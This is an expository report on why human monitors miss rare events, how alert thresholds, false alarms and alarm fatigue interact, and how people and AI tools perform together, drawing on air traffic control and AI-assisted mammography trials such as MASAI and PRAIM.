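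Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to the vigilance decrement, they have disagreed about whether a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity explains it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to two experiments from 1963, one supporting each explanation. The National Academies' chapter, written about thirty years later, concluded that the decrement often reflects a change in the criterion. Sensitivity seemed to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come fast or the watcher has to hold something in memory.

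A simpler possible explanation is that people stop looking. Someone who daydreams for two minutes reports nothing in that time, so both hits and false alarms fall. In the statistics, this looks like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate add that many vigilance experiments produce few false alarms, which leaves little data for calculating these measures. The distinction matters to designers because a brighter signal helps with lost sensitivity, but not when someone is looking away.

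### Why people get worse at watching

One explanation for the decline in performance is that monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can restore it. If so, harder monitoring tasks should produce a steeper decline, and several experiments have found that they do. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites one in which accuracy fell further when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember other things. This is worrying for jobs that require people to remember where aircraft are. The explanation also fits people's reports of how tiring monitoring is.

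A second explanation is that people have too little to do, so they get bored and their minds wander. If so, extra work should help. In 1959 the psychologist Paul Bakan found that people missed fewer signals when an added job kept them attentive, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. Brian Shackel had already discovered this as a participant in a 1952 experiment with the clock test. He scored as well after several nights without sleep as before, because he had stopped watching the pointer. He paced the room and counted the pointer's clicks instead, which was hard but easier than staring, and pressed the button when his count and the pointer disagreed.

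The third explanation is that people keep their capacity but gradually devote less of it to the watch, because something else seems more worthwhile. The competing goal may be as minor as planning dinner. This explanation best accounts for the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since a few words of encouragement can change how hard people try but can't restore depleted capacity. Feedback seems to work in a similar way. In an 18-minute experiment reported in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), sensitivity fell much less among people who received regular feedback (an effect size of 0.40) than among those who didn't (1.09). Rewards can help too, though Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which the benefit lasted only briefly.

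None of the three explanations fits all the evidence. All three predict that a break helps, so recovery after a rest doesn't show which is right. Some experiments find the worst decline in hard tasks and others in easy ones, and it may be that both extremes are bad. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance declined at low and high mental load but held steady at a middle level, although a later experiment did not reproduce this. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call the cause a central open question. The second and third explanations both imply that taking away a watcher's other work can make the watching worse, which matters for task allocation.

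### How much of this happens at work

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a pointless watch on people who have no reason to care about it. The evidence from real jobs is thin. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, and only four earlier studies of people doing their actual jobs:

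- A British wartime report found that radar operators got worse after 30 minutes when searching for submarines, and after 45 when searching for aircraft.
- A later study mixed simulated targets into live air traffic data and found no decrement among 16 radar operators.
- Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, and take a break when they chose, detected as many fictional threats as colleagues on the usual 20-minute sessions.
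- Norwegian radiologists found slightly fewer cancers as they worked through a batch of mammograms, about 5 per cent fewer after 100 cases.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 experts who had read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Their cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them over two hours without a proper break. They also got faster and raised fewer false alarms. They called back 4.66 per cent of women for further tests at the start of a session, but only 3.24 per cent by the 200th case. In a national programme that screens 2 million women a year, that difference would come to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

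This is strong evidence that laboratory results can mislead, but reading mammograms differs from watching radar. The experts set their own pace, chose their own breaks, and could look away without a cancer disappearing from the screen. When the process sets the pace, the decrement does seem to occur outside the laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people supervising an automated car became worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions.

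Air traffic control falls somewhere in between. The traffic sets the pace. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) draws on experience in an airport tower and describes orderly periods that alternate with sudden peaks. But a controller with nine aircraft on the screen is constantly predicting, deciding and talking, which is unlike the clock test. A controller who only watched a machine do this work would be in a situation much closer to that test.

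### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when the targets are rare, however long they have been working. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In an experiment with artificial baggage images, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

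People appear to miss rare targets mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "no target", while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift is probably smaller. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that, in eye-movement studies, searchers look at fewer objects in each image.

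Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so expertise offers little protection. In a 2017 undercover test of American airport screening, screeners missed over 70 per cent of mock weapons and explosives. The rarity of such items may have contributed, but the test can't show this because nobody repeated it with weapons in half the bags. Most laboratory studies also use targets that appear in 2 to 5 per cent of images, far more often than real bombs appear in luggage.

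Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms. Many airports use a similar method called threat image projection, in which the computer inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught each one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

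However, feedback can also impair monitoring. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned the result after every image. If the feedback is "correct, no target" 99 times out of 100, people mostly learn that targets are rare. Feedback may therefore keep people trying but make them more reluctant to report anything. Threat image projection avoids this problem because screeners learn from its feedback that threats do turn up.

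### What a tireless watcher's alerts are worth

A machine has none of these weaknesses because it applies the same criterion to every case, no matter how many it has checked or how rarely it has found an event. But when events are rare, most of its alerts can still be false, as with the readback checker, and many dangers are far rarer than wrong readbacks.

Suppose a tool makes a million checks, and 1 in every 10,000 involves a real event. It detects 99 per cent of real events and wrongly raises an alert in 1 per cent of harmless cases. It catches 99 of the 100 real events but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases, so only about 1 alert in 100 is real. In general,

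share of alerts that are real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate].

Improving detection barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Even if a tool caught all 100 events, only about 1 alert in 100 would be real. That share depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which has to fall to about the base rate, here 1 in 10,000, before even half the alerts are real. A supplier who advertises "99 per cent accuracy" therefore tells a buyer very little about how often staff will respond to an alert and find nothing wrong.

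The tool still helps, because one alert in 100 is a real event, compared with one in 10,000 of all cases. But Wolfe's participants missed 30 per cent of targets when only 1 per cent of cases contained one. If the person checking the alerts did as badly, they would catch only about 69 of the 100 events, even though the tool had flagged 99.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold, the strength of evidence needed to trigger an alert, reduces false alarms but adds misses. How many it adds depends on how well the tool separates real events from harmless cases. If the tool's evidence scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, signal detection theory gives these results for the same tool and million checks.

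| False-alarm rate | Real events caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100 | 99,990 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 82 | 100 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

Each additional event caught brings more false alarms than the last. Going from the bottom row to the one above it catches 12 more events and adds 900 false alarms, or 75 per event. Going up one more row catches only 5 more events and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 1,800 per event. If each false alarm takes a minute to check, that is 30 hours of work for every additional event caught. That much work may be worthwhile for a possible mid-air collision, but probably not for a bag that staff will X-ray again anyway.

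Designers have good reason to choose a low threshold, because a missed event can lead to an inquiry and a lawsuit, while a false alarm costs the manufacturer nothing and takes a minute of the monitoring person's time. But the sum above holds only if that person checks the 9,000th false alarm as carefully as the first. If people start to ignore alerts, a lower threshold can reduce the number of events that anyone acts on.

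### What false alarms do to people

Hospitals have the most experience with automatic alerts. In 2014, a team led by nurse researcher Barbara Drew published a count of every alarm from bedside monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. In 31 days, the monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Many were silent, but staff still heard 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The team examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent of them false.

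Staff who hear this many alarms may respond slowly, turn down the volume or stop responding. This is called *alarm fatigue*, a slightly misleading name because well-rested staff can have it too. In 2015, the paediatrician Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported on video recordings of nurses in a children's hospital. No action was needed for 87 per cent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had received more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. Nurses with many alarms may also have had more to do, so this doesn't prove that the alarms slowed them down.

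James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were genuine, so when a quarter of the alarms were genuine, they responded to about a quarter. This is a poor strategy unless people have some other way to tell which alarms are genuine. If 25 out of 100 alarms are genuine, someone who responds to 25 at random will catch about 6 of the genuine ones.

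In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect alerting tools and estimated that a tool that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than no tool. This figure is easy to misuse because it covers all of a tool's judgements, including the times it correctly stays silent, and because laboratory experiments present far more real events than most jobs do. The tool in the calculation above is right 99 per cent of the time, well above that threshold, but 99 of every 100 alerts it raises are false.

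Air traffic control is an important exception. Wickens and other colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts at American en route centres and found that 45 per cent were false. The share varied from 28 to 58 per cent between centres, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond, and the researchers found no sign that they ignored more true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic anyway, so they could judge an alert at a glance, whereas a nurse in another room has only the sound to judge by. Most of the alerts were also true. The result may not hold for airport towers, where aircraft routinely fly closer together and conflict alerts can be frequent, as they are at Washington National Airport.

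### Graded alerts and AI filters

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, even when the evidence for one event is much stronger than for another. A graded alert conveys some of that difference, for instance by showing red for a probable event and amber for a possible one. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) compared the two in an experiment in which participants also had a second task. People who received graded alerts trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often and did better at both tasks. When participants could check the alerts against the raw data, doing so lowered second-task performance for those with on-off alarms but not for those with graded alerts.

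The table above suggests why. Suppose the tool shows red for cases that pass the strictest threshold and amber for those that pass only the 1 per cent threshold. The red alerts contain 82 real events and 100 false alarms, so nearly half are real and each deserves an immediate response. The amber alerts contain the other 17 real events that the tool catches, among 9,899 false alarms. People can check amber alerts at a quieter moment if the events can wait. But someone who learns to ignore them altogether is in effect using the strictest threshold and will miss those 17 events. Grading helps people decide where to look first, but it doesn't make the tool better at distinguishing real events from false ones.

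An AI filter might silence false alarms by checking evidence that the original alarm doesn't use. A loose electrode, for example, can set off a heart monitor's alarm by making the heart seem to have stopped. If the blood pressure sensor shows a regular pulse, the heart is beating, and software that reads both sensors can silence the alarm. In 2015, PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for researchers, held a competition to build such filters. The scoring formula gave five times as much weight to silencing a true alarm as to letting a false one through.

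Whether an alarm filter makes patients safer depends on how nurses on the ward already respond to alarms. Suppose staff hear 1,000 alarms a day, of which 110 are real, and a filter silences 80 per cent of the false ones and 2 per cent of the real ones. Staff would then hear 286 alarms a day, and more than one in three would be real, up from one in nine. The filter would also silence about two real alarms a day. If nurses had been ignoring a fifth of all alarms, they would have been missing about 22 real ones a day, and the filter could easily be an improvement. If they had been responding to every alarm, the filter would make patients less safe. A hospital can test a filter by running it for a few months without letting it silence anything, to see which real alarms it would have suppressed, and then measuring how quickly nurses respond once it is in use. The fall in the number of alarms is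 the easiest result to report, but it doesn't show how many real alarms were suppressed or whether nurses respond faster.

Filters may also help in baggage screening by weakening the low-prevalence effect. If software could clear 90 per cent of bags without clearing any threats, threats would be ten times as common among the bags that people still saw. This might make a difference for prohibited knives, but it would hardly matter for real bombs, which would still almost never appear. Nobody would look at the cleared bags, though, so any threat the software missed would go through.

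### What can be handed over, and what comes back

Machines are well suited to watching for a signal that has an exact definition, that a sensor can record reliably, and that a person can check quickly after an alert. An aircraft climbing past its assigned altitude meets these conditions, provided the assigned altitude is in the computer. So does a patient's blood oxygen staying below a set level for a minute, since the delay removes many brief false readings. Watching for anything that "looks wrong" is much harder to automate, because no designer can list in advance what that includes. For example, a nurse may notice only that a patient has become quieter. An AI system trained on past cases may learn some such signs, but rare emergencies supply few examples for training or testing it.

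When a tool takes over the checking, someone still has to notice if the tool stops working, and this can be harder than the original task. Suppose a controller used to catch a wrong altitude once a week, and the tool that now does the checking fails without warning once every two years. The controller now has to watch for an event that may come up only a dozen times in a career. A failed tool may also look like a quiet day, since no alert sounds in either case.

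Machines can take over part of this second watch. A program can send the tool an artificial conflict every few minutes, out of the controller's sight, and sound an alarm if the tool doesn't detect it. This catches a crashed program or a dead data feed without relying on anyone's vigilance. It won't reveal a kind of conflict that the tool was never able to recognise, because whoever wrote the test is unlikely to have thought of it either. A person has to keep looking at the traffic to find those conflicts, and is more likely to do so if the job still gives them a reason to.

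## A person and a machine checking the same thing

When a person keeps checking the traffic alongside a tool, each can catch some of what the other misses. How much they catch together depends on which one checks first, whether either has access to the other's answer, and how often both miss the same thing.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a controller and a program both look for pairs of aircraft that may come too close. An employer can combine them in four ways.

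| Arrangement | In air traffic control | If the program misses a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The machine screens first | The program clears most pairs and shows the controller only the rest | The controller never sees it |
| The person goes first and the machine checks | The controller chooses an instruction, and the program tests it before it goes out | The controller has already looked without help |
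| Both judge independently | Both search the same traffic, and neither sees the other's answer | The controller looks without help |
| The machine advises while the person judges | The program marks pairs on the screen as the controller searches | The controller looks, but the missing mark suggests there is nothing to find |

One arrangement can turn into another without anyone redesigning the tool. A conflict alert may start as an independent second check, but it becomes advice once the controller takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the traffic is safe.

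The employer also needs a rule for disagreements. The rule can let either the person or the machine raise the alarm alone, or it can require both to agree. If the machine screens first and nobody checks what it clears, both have to agree in effect, because the controller sees only the conflicts the machine flags.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the controller alone misses 20 per cent of conflicts and the program alone misses 10 per cent. If either may raise the alarm, a conflict goes unnoticed only when both miss it:

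share missed by both = share the machine misses × share of those that the person also misses.

Suppose the program misses 10 per cent of conflicts and the controller misses 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, the controller also misses 20 per cent of the conflicts the program misses, so 2 per cent of all conflicts go unnoticed. If the controller misses half of the conflicts the program misses, 5 per cent go unnoticed. If the controller simply follows the program, 10 per cent go unnoticed, the same as with the program alone.

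Letting either the controller or the program raise the alarm can increase false alarms. If the controller wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless pairs and the program wrongly flags 8 per cent, the combined rate is 13 per cent minus the share that both flag. The middle row of the table assumes that the program also flags half of the pairs that the controller wrongly flags.

| | Either may raise the alarm: missed | Either: false alarms | Both must agree: missed | Both: false alarms |
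|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2% | 12.6% | 28% | 0.4% |
| Half overlap | 5% | 10.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Person follows machine | 10% | 8% | 10% | 8% |

An independent check reduces misses but increases false alarms, or does the reverse, depending on the rule for combining the two judgments. Because conflicts are rare, raising the false alarm rate by even a few percentage points can make false alarms far outnumber real alerts.

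Many systems use neither rule and let the person decide whether to accept the machine's alert. For example, a controller might miss 20 out of 100 conflicts, and an independent program might flag 18 of those. If the controller dismisses a third of those 18 alerts, 8 conflicts are missed instead of 2.

Keeping the controller and the program apart doesn't make their errors independent either, because the same cases may be hard for both. Suppose half the conflicts are easy, and the controller misses 4 per cent of them and the program 2 per cent. The other half are hard, and the controller misses 36 per cent of them and the program 18 per cent. Their average miss rates are still 20 and 10 per cent, but 3.3 per cent of all conflicts are now missed by both.

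People and machines can be wrong on the same cases much more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, published counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In the largest, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of growths in the bowel. Their first answers were wrong 23 per cent of the time, and the AI's 27 per cent. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 6 per cent of judgements, but both were wrong in 13 per cent.

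### Over-reliance and justified trust

*Over-reliance* is accepting a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without checking as much as the situation requires. Psychologists have studied it under two names. *Automation bias* is giving a machine's advice more weight than the evidence supports, as when a controller issues a recommended turn although the radar shows another aircraft in the way. *Complacency* is checking too little because the machine has usually been right, as when a controller stops looking for conflicts that the program hasn't marked. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice.

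Trusting advice without checking it can also be justified, depending on how often the machine is wrong in similar cases, how much harm an error would do, how likely the person is to spot it, and how much time and effort the check takes. Suppose a tool's suggestions are wrong once in 1,000 times, a check takes 10 seconds, and the person notices half of the wrong ones. Catching one error then takes 2,000 checks on average, or about five and a half hours. That is a poor use of time if the error would add a few minutes to a flight, but worthwhile if it could cause a collision.

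The outcome alone doesn't show whether someone over-relied on the machine. A controller who issues ten risky instructions without checking them has over-relied ten times, even if all ten turn out to be safe. Missing a subtle error after a proper check isn't over-reliance. Most experiments count how often people go along with a machine that is wrong, so their figures include some mistakes by people who checked properly.

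### From cockpits to AI advice

The classic experiments come from aviation. Aviation Today (2000) described one in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. When the aid failed, its users did far worse than the students who had only the instruments. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked, according to *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on the same research.

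Professionals make these errors too. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced controllers a simulated sector and a device that predicted conflicts several minutes ahead. Near the end, the device missed a conflict, and considerably fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Busy controllers, who are the most likely to want such a device, are therefore also the most likely to stop checking it.

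An AI's mistakes can mislead a person checking the same thing. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to about 45 per cent.

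But people also reject good advice. In the seven clinical studies, when a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 9 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on the study. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor kept the wrong answer 19 to 84 per cent of the time. The second error was more likely in six of the seven studies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cites research in which people discounted correct AI advice. Training that only makes people more suspicious of AI could therefore make a person and an AI perform worse together.

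### Warnings and first answers

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those participants followed fewer wrong directives from the aid, but they overlooked just as many events that it had failed to flag. This is probably because a warned person can examine advice on the screen but has nothing to examine when an alert is missing. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so adding a colleague doesn't guarantee an independent check.

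Telling people that they will have to answer for their performance doesn't clearly help. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers told airline pilots this, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots "remembered" signs that would have confirmed the automation's message but had never appeared, so an investigator who asks a pilot or controller whether they checked can't rely on the answer alone.

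A third remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people followed wrong AI advice less often if they had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it than if the advice appeared at once with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies all answered first, so those studies can't show how much it helps, but they do show that people can rely too much on AI even then. Answering first may also make people defend a wrong answer, and it takes time that a controller may not have.

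### When the pair beats the better partner

The largest body of evidence on working with AI compares a person and an AI together with each alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). On average, the pair did better than the person alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). When the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

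In one set of experiments in the analysis, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either did alone. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

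Campagner and colleagues express a similar idea mathematically. Suppose the person changes nothing when the two agree. The pair can then outperform both the person alone and the machine alone only if the machine is usually wrong when the person overrules it, and the person was usually wrong when they give way. Three of their seven clinical studies showed such a gain. In the other four, the machine performed better than the person and was not usually wrong when overruled.

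In a study of knee scans, radiologists working with an AI scored 77 per cent and the AI scored 80 per cent, mainly because the radiologists deferred too little. They kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 21 times. The study calls the problem a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these counts suggest a different problem.

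These results are not enough to justify removing the person from a monitoring job whenever the AI is more accurate. In over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the average is weak evidence about the other three arrangements. It also doesn't measure what happens when the AI stops working. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three increasingly demanding aims for a person who oversees AI: taking over when it fails, catching its errors, and achieving better results together than either could alone. A person may be worth keeping to take over when the AI fails, even if the pair never achieves the third aim.

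Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, pairs again did worse than the better partner alone (−0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have misread some, but the similarity to the earlier result is reassuring.

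Pairs of a person and a machine did better when they divided the work than when both did all of it. This wasn't clear in 2024, when only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. The result is still a correlation, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, although many designers hope that explanations will help people spot an AI system's mistakes. In the 2026 analysis, working with an AI improved people's performance over working unaided by more when the AI gave explanations, but they could still perform worse than the AI alone.

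Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to believe the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions where people got that feedback. When people were shown AI explanations, the pair did better than the better partner alone if people also got feedback (0.30) and worse if they didn't (−0.31). No experiment varied only the feedback, so the difference may have another cause.

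The idea is plausible, since explanations are little help to people who can't tell good ones from bad. But controllers would rarely get such feedback, because once they act on an alert, someone has to reconstruct the flight paths to tell whether the alert was right.

Confidence displays may fail simply because the AI's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with several AI systems that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a rise of 0.1 went with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the better partner. A buyer comparing two equally accurate tools should therefore ask how confident each one is when it is wrong.

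### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence from real work comes from breast-cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested both machine screening and machine advice, used together. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI.

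*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total, so a person saw every image. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were to switch the marks on only after reading the image themselves.

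Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, because the researchers hoped that knowing when cancer was more likely would weaken the low-prevalence effect. The radiologists were told to recall women with scores in the top 1 per cent for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39 per cent of these women.

Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, an increase of 29 per cent. False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) were nearly the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent, from 109,692 to 61,248. Reading time may have fallen by less, because a radiologist who knows that nobody else will read an image may take longer over it.

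The main test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was below the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the AI procedure passed, but the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

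Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. This rise needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones probably would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second leads to needless treatment. Later screening rounds should help show how many there were of each.

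MASAI is still unusually good evidence that a machine can take over much of a second reader's work without more cancers being missed. It tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. The radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Dratsch's results suggest that novices might have followed wrong advice more often.

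### The German study

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, was larger but not randomised (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Its 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI software. Two radiologists still read every examination, and the AI group included any examination that at least one of them had read with the software.

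The software combined two of the four arrangements. Before anyone read the images, it tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 per cent of examinations that it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

| Per 1,000 women | MASAI with AI | MASAI without | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without |
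|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| False positives | 14.6 | 14.5 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

The PRAIM figures include a large statistical correction. Some radiologists used the AI software for examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without. Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks on their method, but it can't rule out hidden differences between the groups as random assignment can. Some of them also work for the company that makes the software. More than half of the increase came from abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which don't always become dangerous. The study left interval cancers to a later follow-up.

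PRAIM's most useful contribution is its count of what the radiologists and the software each caught. The software's safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 examinations that they had judged clear. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers without the alert. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had tagged normal.

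That is one cancer in about 7,700 examinations, compared with one in 64 among the rest. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 seconds on the others. They therefore spent about 84 hours reading tagged examinations for each of those 20 cancers. Reading the tagged images faster looks more like justified trust than over-reliance, unless the follow-up reveals many cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

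These times don't show that AI made reading faster, because the researchers couldn't measure times in the comparison group, and normal images may be quicker to read anyway. The study's 57 per cent cut in workload is hypothetical and assumes that nobody reads the tagged images. In that case, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent above the comparison group's and recalls would have fallen by 15 per cent, but the 20 cancers would have been missed.

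Smaller studies have tried other arrangements. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) had AI check images in Hungary after two radiologists had read them. This extra check could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader in Britain with an independent AI reader. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32 per cent and detection rose by 17.7 per cent. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its alarm threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones.

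### From stored images to live traffic

Screening radiologists set their own pace. In PRAIM, the median reading time for safety-net examinations was 99 seconds, and radiologists in both studies could send a difficult case to a meeting with colleagues. An air traffic controller who gets an alert two minutes before a loss of separation can't set the pace or wait for a meeting, and must also attend to the other aircraft in the sector. Both screening procedures required radiologists, in some form, to answer before seeing the machine's marks, which may be impossible for a controller in the time available.

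A controller's traffic and alerts peak together, so workload makes the second check least dependable when it is most needed. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe the same problem for a submarine crew member who has to review AI warnings about cyberattacks. The crew member is busiest in the conditions where a real attack would do the most damage. They propose sending fewer low-value warnings when the person is busy, but haven't yet tested this.

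The effect on the earlier calculation could be large. Suppose the program always misses 10 per cent of conflicts. If a controller also misses 10 per cent of those in quiet periods and 60 per cent in busy ones, the share of all conflicts that both miss rises from 1 to 6 per cent. An average over the whole day would hide this increase, especially if most of the day is quiet.

Mistakes are also easier to count in screening than in air traffic control. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a registry records most of the cancers that readers missed. Air traffic control has no equivalent of either. Each instruction changes the traffic that the controller and the program will judge next, while one woman's mammogram has no effect on another's.

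The screening trials are therefore a good model for testing a shared check, but their results can't replace such a test. A test of a conflict detection tool should measure the share of the tool's misses that controllers still catch. Researchers can measure this in a simulator by making the tool miss some conflicts without warning, in both light and heavy traffic, after the controllers have used it long enough to trust it.

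## Spatial reasoning in traffic control

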